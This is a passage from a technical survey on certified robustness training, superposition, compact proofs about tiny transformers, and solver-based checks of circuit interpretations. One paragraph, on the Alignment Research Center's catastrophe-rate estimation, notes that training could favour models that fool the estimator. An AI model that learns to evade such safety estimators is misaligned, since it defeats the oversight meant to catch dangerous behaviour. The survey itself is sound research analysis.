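Most certified training uses the interval bound propagation described earlier, in which each layer multiplies the centre of a box by W and its radius by |W|. The first box is centred on a training image, and its radius is the permitted change ε. After the last layer, the intervals limit how far each wrong class's score can exceed the right one's, and the loss uses these limits in place of the actual scores.

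Every step is simple arithmetic, so gradient-based training can adjust the weights to tighten the final bounds. Training usually starts with a tiny ε and increases it gradually. The stability penalty uses similar bounds on hidden neurons instead of on the final scores.

Networks trained with interval bounds can usually be proven robust on more inputs than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. According to earlier research cited by Mao and colleagues, this is because tighter bounds make the training problem harder to optimise.

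### Why tight intervals restrict a network

Interval bounds are loose when a network adds something in one place and subtracts it in another. Suppose two hidden units compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the output is their sum. The output equals 2·x1, so x2 has no effect. If each input can change by up to 0.1, each hidden unit has a radius of 0.2, and the interval method gives the output a radius of 0.4, although the true radius is 0.2. The method takes the absolute values of the weights at each layer, which removes the minus sign before the x2 terms can cancel.

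Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius. Here it is 0.5. In a network without activation functions, tightness reaches 1 only if all the paths from any given input to any given output change the output in the same direction, so that none cancel. Non-negative weights guarantee this, but they limit what a network can compute.

The exact condition is weaker but still strict. Under it, the designer of a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 of 100. Even a network that outputs both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 violates the condition. Zero weights can avoid this restriction, because when an input has only one path to an output, no other path can cancel its effect.

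Cancellation can also mislead a human reader into thinking that x2 matters in the example. If no paths cancel, following any one of them shows whether the input raises or lowers the output. Interval training could therefore make connections easier to trace, and Chu and colleagues got more recognisable coefficients from constraints that favour non-negative weights. But Mao and colleagues studied bounds and accuracy, and did not test whether people could interpret their networks.

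A ReLU network's tightness varies with the input, so the researchers measured it for tiny changes to each image. The table shows results for one small architecture on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255.

| Training | Tightness | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Adversarial, with a light interval penalty (IBP-R) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
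| Intervals on a small box around an attack (SABR) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals on the full box (IBP) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

After adversarial training, the interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide. Interval training made them nearly exact but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. It also didn't give the most proofs, because a complete verifier can work with somewhat loose bounds. At 8/255, however, the two methods with the tightest bounds proved about 31% of images robust, compared with 27.9% for the light penalty. So a network needs somewhat tight bounds to be verifiable, but full interval training often makes them tighter than necessary.

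Larger networks start with looser bounds. In a randomly initialised linear network with two layers and 500 hidden units, tightness is about 0.056. Tightness falls with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth, so deeper networks need stronger regularisation. In the experiments, widening a network usually increased the share of images proved robust, though mostly by less than a percentage point. Under interval training, adding layers beyond the seventh made results worse.

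### What certified training costs now

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) re-evaluated the main methods. Most earlier papers reported one hand-tuned network per method, which makes comparisons unreliable because every method can trade accuracy for proofs. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran an automated search of 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and kept the networks that no other run beat on both measures. The table shows some of the best. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted mix of the adversarial and interval losses.

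| Task and perturbation | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these results are much better than the stability penalty's, though the penalty was tested on a different network with an older solver. The loss of accuracy is still very large. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs right, while the most robust network in the table at 8/255 gets about half right.

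The true loss of accuracy is probably even larger. Kaulen and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, chose their settings using the test images, and their results were worse when they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled and that plain interval training, which dates from 2018, is still among the best methods there.

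Robustness training clearly helps the solver. On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the set of best networks unchanged and reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Mao and colleagues note that typically only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and perturbations this field studies. Certified training also smooths the loss around each image. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports about three times less fragmentation after interval training than after one form of adversarial training, which makes it easier for an attack to find the real worst case.

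### Which pixels matter to a robust network

The idea that robust networks are more interpretable goes back to around 2019, when Tsipras and colleagues and then Engstrom and colleagues reported that adversarially trained image classifiers had features closer to what people see. These classifiers' saliency maps were also less noisy than those of ordinary ones and tended to highlight parts of the object. The proposed explanation is that a network can withstand small changes to its input only if it relies on features that those changes don't destroy.

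*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists similar observations for networks with Lipschitz constraints and networks trained to have small gradients. However, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that most of these claims rest on looking at pictures.

Much less research has looked at the features of certified networks. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) compares them with other networks by finding the neurons that a robustness proof depends on. The method takes the interval the solver computes for each neuron in the last hidden layer, then removes as many neurons as it can while the proof still holds.

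For example, suppose three neurons contribute between 2 and 3, between 0.1 and 0.4, and between −0.2 and 0.1 to the right class's lead over a wrong one. The lead is at least 1.9, which proves the prediction. The first neuron alone guarantees a lead of at least 2, so the proof doesn't need the other two. The method ranks neurons by their largest possible contribution and tries to discard half of the candidates at each step, to avoid testing them one at a time.

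The remaining sets were small. For an adversarially trained digit classifier with 1,000 neurons in that layer, a proof needed 5.6 of them on average. The researchers then mapped which pixels affected the most important neuron in each proof:

- With ordinary training, the neuron responded to parts of the object but also to background pixels.
- With adversarial training, it responded to fewer background pixels.
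- With certified training (a method called CROWN-IBP), it ignored most of the background but also missed meaningful parts of the object.
- With COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training, it ignored the background and kept more of the object.

Training against larger changes made the neurons respond to fewer pixels. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that proofs rely on fewer input features as training emphasizes robustness more. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy, since a classifier that uses only part of an object has less information to classify it with.

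The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the maps by eye and the networks differed in source and size. A short proof also isn't necessarily meaningful. On digits with changes of up to 0.02, proofs about the ordinary network needed an average of 2.2 neurons, fewer than proofs about any of the robust networks, yet its most important neurons responded to more of the background than those of the other networks.

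### How overlapping features could make a network vulnerable

Pixel maps don't show how a network stores its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested a link between adversarial attacks and superposition, in which features overlap so that activating one slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference is small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can choose an input that makes many small interferences add up.

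Suppose 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. Raising each of them by 0.01 raises the network's reading of the target by about 0.2. Together, these changes move the input by a Euclidean distance of about 0.1. Moving the target feature itself by the same distance would raise the reading by only 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in 30 small models trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present across the models. When features were rarer, the models packed more of them into the 20 dimensions. Attacks generally did more damage to these models, but vulnerability dipped at the point where models arranged their features in opposite pairs.

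The researchers also tested the reverse direction by training the models on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped half as much on average after the training.

Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much.

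A strong attack on the classifier gave a more direct sign. It raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by nudging many features at once.

### Dropping the weak features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked whether adversarial training leads these toy models to keep all their features and arrange them better, or to stop representing some of them. Elimadi found that adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones, mostly those that interfered more with the rest.

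In a second experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be easy to attack. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model kept only the 30 strong features. The ordinary model kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

The robust model still uses superposition, because it has 30 features in 20 dimensions, but that is 1.5 features per dimension instead of 5. Elimadi's explanation is that an attack can easily distort a weak feature, which adds more to the loss than if the model ignored the feature altogether.

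The clean result depends heavily on how Elimadi built the data. The attacks could move an input by about a tenth of its typical length. At these sparsity levels, about three to seven strong features are active at a time, so that distance is roughly 1, or five times the highest value a weak feature can have. No model could have recovered the weak features reliably under such an attack. Features in real networks are unlikely to divide so neatly into strong and weak. Elimadi's model also only had to reconstruct its input, not classify anything.

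### Measuring features in trained networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a measure that works on trained networks. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how strongly each of its features activates over many inputs. Each feature's share of the total is p_i. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

and the number of effective features is F = e^H. Dividing by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

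If four features have equal shares, then F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the layer relies mostly on one feature. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

In toy models where the researchers could also calculate superposition from the weights, the two values correlated at 0.94. In real networks, the result depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than trusting the absolute numbers.

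They adversarially trained classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, effective features should have decreased everywhere. Instead, the result depended on how hard the task was and how much capacity the network had:

- When a network had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases to twice the original number.
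- With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%.
- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but later layers had up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the later layers no longer gained any.

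The researchers conclude that robustness training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity but removes features from a network without it. This could explain why the toy models always lost features, since they had only 20 dimensions for 100 features. It might also explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition in a similar ResNet, because they used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the two studies used different measures.

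The pattern also has exceptions. Mild adversarial training sometimes added features where stronger training removed them, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The researchers have no explanation for either.

### Easier to read because there is less to read

If a network loses features, it may become easier to interpret because it represents less. In Elimadi's second experiment, someone interpreting the robust model would have 30 features to identify instead of 100, with less overlap between them. But the model no longer contains any information about the other 70. Gorton and Lewis describe the same trade-off, since superposition lets a network simulate a much larger one, and removing it gives up that advantage.

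Whether this is a good trade depends on what the lost features detected. Losing a feature that responds to background pixels makes a classifier simpler and more trustworthy, but losing one that detects part of the object makes it simpler but worse, as seems to have happened in the certified networks that Banerjee and colleagues studied. A fair comparison of readability would therefore need an equally accurate ordinary network, perhaps a smaller one.

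Fewer features don't guarantee clearer neurons either. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier research found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads copies of each feature across several neurons as a backup.

If a network gained features, any improvement in its readability cannot be explained by having fewer of them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such networks may replace shortcuts with richer features that people recognise, or that only networks that lose features become easier to read. Their measure cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it counts features without testing whether people can understand them. Elimadi also leaves open whether less superposition makes real networks easier to interpret. All three studies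 of superposition used adversarial training, so there is no comparable measurement for certified networks.

### Do clearer features make a network more robust?

Some researchers have tried the opposite approach, making features clearer in the hope of improving robustness. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on features from a frozen image network. They compared ordinary features with those from a sparse autoencoder and those from a network whose training allowed only non-negative values, a constraint that makes each feature respond mostly to one class.

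On photographs in 100 classes, the ordinary and non-negative features gave almost the same accuracy when the training labels were correct (66.8% and 66.7%). When 90% of the labels were random wrong ones, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the autoencoder's and 48.1% with the non-negative ones. The clearer features were also more robust to random noise in the images.

A toy calculation in the paper suggests why. Suppose a single neuron helps decide which of two features, x1 or x2, is larger. If the labels are correct, a polysemantic neuron that computes x1 − x2 separates the two classes better than one that computes x1 alone. Wrong labels hurt the polysemantic neuron more, and once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the simpler neuron does better.

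These results are useful but concern a different kind of robustness. Random noise pushes overlapping features in all directions, so most of the interference cancels out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up. Zhang and colleagues did not report attacks or proofs in their main experiments. The clearer features were also sparser, and sparsity alone can prevent a classifier from fitting wrong labels.

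*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) comes closer to the question because it deals with attacks. It describes a training method that keeps a network's explanations stable when someone attacks the input. The resulting classifiers were robust in a variety of settings and had features similar to those of adversarially trained networks. But a person may not be able to understand a stable explanation, and resisting known attacks doesn't prove that a network is robust.

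## Using an understanding of a network to shorten proofs

The designs and training methods described so far change a network to make it easier to verify or interpret. Another approach is to leave the network as it is, work out how it computes its answers, and use that knowledge to avoid checking most of its inputs. If this works, a better interpretation should lead to a proof that takes less computation.

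*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries to shorten proofs about very small transformers by using an understanding of how they work. It proves lower bounds on accuracy, such as a guarantee that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of all possible inputs. Unlike the robustness proofs in earlier sections, these bounds cover every possible input but allow some mistakes.

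Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network with this architecture, the calculation never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The researchers then run the calculation on one network's weights. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

A lower bound of 0 on accuracy is always valid and takes no computation, but it is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A compact proof is a compromise that uses far fewer operations than brute force and still gives an informative bound.

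### How the network finds the largest number

The networks receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts. Each has a single attention head and no other layers. On average they answer 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences correctly.

The head scores each number in the sequence, and the score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so 43 gets about 3.4 times as much as 42 would. In the sequence 40, 25, 43, 12, nearly 98% of the attention goes to 43. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so 43 contributes the most.

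Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

### How each piece removes cases

The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so it cannot be worse than the worst of those copies. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that they only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 40, 25, 43, 12, they check 43 and 12 with 40, and again with 25, but never with both at once.

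This leaves about 87,000 combinations, each with a few variants. The order of the numbers has little effect, so the researchers can assume the worst order instead of checking every one and lose little accuracy. They also calculate shared intermediate results only once. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. The researchers call the proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position.

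A shorter, sub-cubic proof relies on how steeply attention rises with the size of a number. If the largest number is 43, any number up to 38 gets less than 1/480 as much attention. Which of these smaller numbers is in the sequence hardly matters, so the researchers can assume the one that would hurt the model's output most when copied. That leaves only about 2,000 pairs of largest and last numbers to check, again with a few variants. However, if another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as a mistake.

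Knowing which parts of the network vary also helps to combine worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of f and g, and both depend on a setting that is either A or B:

- Under A, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1.
- Under B, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11.

The sum is never below 9, but minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines f from B with g from A. If one knows that g depends mostly on the setting, one can move its average (0 under A, 10 under B) into f. The new f is always 10 and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9. This trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

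The table shows averages over the 151 networks. The last row uses a simpler description of attention, in which a single pattern, "larger numbers score higher", determines all the scores apart from a bounded error.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
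| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |

The savings are much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would need about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

### Measuring what remains unexplained

The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of understanding. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as a table with 64^4 rows, one per sequence, and 64 scores in each row, or 2^30 values in total. The cubic proof treats the network as several smaller tables.

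Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding. But the two measures are partly linked by construction, because a smaller table also takes fewer operations to check. The part of the proof they couldn't shorten is stronger evidence. They knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do this, and they found no way to bound that part of the network with less computation than multiplying the matrices out in full.

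The researchers also tested whether more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds. The "larger numbers score higher" pattern is approximate, and it fits some of the 151 networks better than others. In the attention scores, this pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was generally tighter for networks with a higher ratio. In one group of proofs, the ratio explained about 41% of the variation in tightness.

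The networks share an architecture and differ only in their random start, yet those that more closely match a simple description are easier to prove things about. This is relevant to whether one design can make networks easier both to verify and to interpret. However, the evidence is a correlation in one toy task, and the description covers only how attention depends on the numbers.

Across different kinds of proof, the relationship reverses, and those that use more understanding give looser bounds. The extra understanding is used to shorten the proof, usually by replacing part of the network with something simpler and allowing for the error this introduces.

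### Small errors in the worst case

Allowing for errors in the interpretation is the main obstacle to scaling the method. An interpretation never matches a trained network perfectly, and what it leaves out looks like noise. A proof must hold for any such noise, so researchers have to assume that all the small errors combine in the most harmful way.

Suppose an interpretation leaves 100 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically sum to about 0.1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Multiplying matrices makes this worse, because each error can amplify the next.

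In the network Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the product left a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately to save computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that for many networks, no short explanation exists of why such errors don't build up.

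### Choosing between rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had examined the same kind of network and proposed different algorithms to explain it. The networks have one hidden ReLU layer, receive two permutations of five objects, and output the permutation that results from combining them. The 120 possible permutations give 14,400 input pairs.

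Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The neurons form groups, and each group uses a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Every permutation only rearranges these points. If a network followed this pattern exactly, its score for the right answer would exceed the next-highest score by the same amount for every pair of inputs, so running it on one pair would be enough to check all 14,400.

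Real networks follow the pattern only approximately. The proof therefore builds an idealised network, runs it once, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is also right.

The researchers tested this on 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, that neurons respond identically to certain subsets of permutations, gave a bound of 0% every time.

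The failures to find a good bound were useful. When Wu and colleagues inspected those networks, they found that many departed from the proposed pattern, for example because some of the necessary neurons were missing. Ablation-style experiments had been less revealing. The original experiments supporting the subset explanation changed activations inside a network and produced effects consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results were again consistent with the explanation.

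A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation. A bad bound is only weak evidence against one, because it may result from the choices made in turning an informal explanation into a proof. For example, some of the worst-case assumptions for the subset explanation may have been stricter than necessary.

### A layer that adds up rectangles

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layer to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such a layer in a transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but had confirmed their description only by running every input.

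Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate integrals. For each of a few frequencies k, apart from a scaling factor, the neurons approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its input weights determine φ, and therefore where the rectangle's height is measured, while the overall size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

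This gives an error bound that takes one pass over the neurons to compute. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the researchers can handle the linear part, z/2, exactly. For |z|/2, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle approximates it closely. The sum of the largest possible errors is a valid bound for every a, b and c.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error bound was 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but this bound is more than ten times the actual error. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap in the next, and Yip and colleagues know of no way to account for this that takes little computation. The bound also covers only how well the layer approximates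 the integral, so it doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Even in those 100 networks, the integral was a close fit for only 82% of the frequencies.

### What an architecture could contribute

None of these studies compares architectures, so any conclusion about design is an inference. The networks are tiny, and nobody designed them to be easy to verify or interpret. The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layers. The networks in the follow-up studies have one ReLU layer, but their attention is either fixed or absent.

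Some of the reduction in proof length comes from the architecture itself. The argument about averages applies to any transformer with a single attention layer and nothing else, whatever it has learned, because attention weights always add up to 1. Researchers would need a new argument for transformers with more layers.

Other ways to shorten a proof rely on regularities that the network learns only approximately, so the proof must also bound the errors. Sometimes a designer could build in the regularity exactly. For example, a network that finds the largest number doesn't need to know the order of its inputs, so leaving out that information would remove one source of error. Some architectures also enforce symmetries that the permutation networks only approximate. To do this, the designer has to know the regularity in advance, which is realistic for toy tasks but much less so for language.

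Weight sparsity might help more generally, since a connection with a weight of exactly zero adds no error. Bilinear layers might also help because they can be analysed exactly from their weights, without approximating a sum by an integral.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with other ways of judging interpretations, such as sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They considered compact proofs especially promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks.) But they noted that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

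### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases as one way around the worst-case problem. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its recent work replaces proofs with estimates. Researchers can make an estimate by assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated and mostly cancel, but the estimate may be wrong.

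The aim is to predict how often a model will do something catastrophic. Testing random inputs is infeasible if the event is very rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18 random inputs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply them.

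The researchers conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. They call this conjecture the matching sampling principle. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, it could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

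That definition would not require a human to understand the explanation. The explanation is input for an algorithm, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that it may be "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". A network could therefore become much easier to predict without becoming easier to interpret.

So far, the method works on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are fully connected networks, like the two-neuron example. The paper's method moves through the network layer by layer, as bound propagation does, but tracks averages and correlations instead of guaranteed limits.

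Suppose a neuron adds up 100 independent inputs, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and every weight is 0.1. Interval bounds allow any sum from −10 to 10, but the sums follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a sum near 10 almost never occurs. After a ReLU, the average output is about 0.40. Tracking correlations among larger groups of neurons makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

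For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random tests would usually find no such event.

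The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than random testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) also reports that the algorithms often take longer to run despite using fewer operations, because the researchers have not optimised the code.

The accuracy guarantee is also much weaker than a proof. It applies only on average over random weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far off and could make a dangerous network look safe. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes training models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Such training could favour models whose rate the algorithm underestimates, so the plan requires an estimator that withstands attempts to fool it.

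Trained networks are harder because training can create specific correlations among many neurons that the current method ignores. The researchers hope to record which correlations matter during training and pass that record to the algorithm. In 2025 they reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. They have since launched an Alignment Research Center contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

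## Using solvers to test interpretations

Compact proofs use an interpretation to shorten a proof. Conversely, researchers can use a solver to check whether an interpretation is faithful. They normally test circuits on sample inputs, but the replication of the sparse transformers showed that a circuit can pass such a test and then fail on slightly different prompts. A solver can instead check every input in a continuous set.

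Hadad and colleagues use solvers to test circuit interpretations of small image networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does the same for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models.

### Joining a circuit to its network

A solver normally checks one network, but testing faithfulness requires comparing two, the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine them into one. They copy the network, fix the copy's ablated parts at zero, and feed the same input to the original and the copy. The solver then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

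In the two-neuron network, suppose the circuit keeps h2 and sets h1 to zero. The outputs of the network and the circuit then differ by h1. At the centre of the square h1 is 0, so a test on that input alone would find a perfect match. If each coordinate can change by 0.1, h1 reaches 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6). The solver could prove agreement with δ = 0.2 but would find a counterexample with δ = 0.1. Over the whole square, the difference reaches 1.

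Joining the networks also gives tighter bounds. Over the square, the network's output and the circuit's output each range from 1 to 3, so a solver that bounded them separately could show only that they differ by at most 2.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network and tried removing one part at a time, beginning with the last layers. They left a part out only if the solver proved that the remaining parts still agreed with the network. For comparison, they ran the same search but replaced the proof with a test on sample images. Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images. In the version with proofs, it also had to work for every image within a small pixel change of those three.

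The table shows average results for four networks. One classifies digits, one classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, one classifies road signs, and one guides a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the runway. The parts are neurons in the digit network and filters (pattern detectors applied across the whole image) in the others.

| Network | Parts | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that pass the solver's check | Circuit size, with proof | Search time, with proof |
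|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Road signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling search took less than a third of a second, but most of its circuits failed on some inputs close to the images used to find them. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger. On digits, they added an average of 4.1 neurons to the sampled circuits and left out 0.8.

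It is less clear that the extra parts help a reader. Hadad and colleagues examined one photograph of a bird, for which the circuit with a proof had an extra filter in the first layer. That filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, which contained most of the harmful pixel changes. It may therefore help the circuit withstand those changes and have little to do with recognising birds. This is only one example, but it shows how a part could matter for a proof and still distract someone who wants to know how the network recognises a bird.

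Wider input sets also lead to larger circuits. When the permitted pixel change on digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The taxiing circuits grew to 7.9 of 8 filters when the permitted change doubled to 0.01. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network is certainly faithful, but it shows almost nothing about which parts of the network matter.

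The results also depend on what counts as agreement. In the main experiments on classifiers, only the score of the correct class had to stay within δ, so the circuit could still predict a different class. For digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a rule that requires the circuit to preserve at least half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Under this rule, sampled circuits needed 5.2 neurons and passed the solver's check 73% of the time, while circuits with proofs needed 12.0 neurons, more than twice as many.

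### Letting the ablated parts vary

Fixing ablated parts at zero or at their average tests the circuit under only one set of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee keeps the circuit's own input fixed and lets the ablated parts take any activations that the full network could produce on nearby images. The solver must prove that the output stays within δ for all of these activations.

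Circuits found by replacing the rest of the network with zeros or averages passed this check between 33% and 63% of the time. Circuits with proofs were about the same size, and on digits they were smaller, with an average of 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for circuits found with zeros. On CIFAR-10, the search took 90 minutes per circuit and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, because the tolerance was very strict.

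A small circuit can be misleading here. If the replacement values come from almost the same image, the ablated parts still carry most of their usual information, so the circuit itself has to contribute little. In one run of a later experiment, which required both guarantees at once, the search removed every part of the network and the empty circuit still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded that result. Allowing more varied replacement values makes the test harder, and the digit circuits grew to 23.2 neurons under that test.

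### Four meanings of "minimal"

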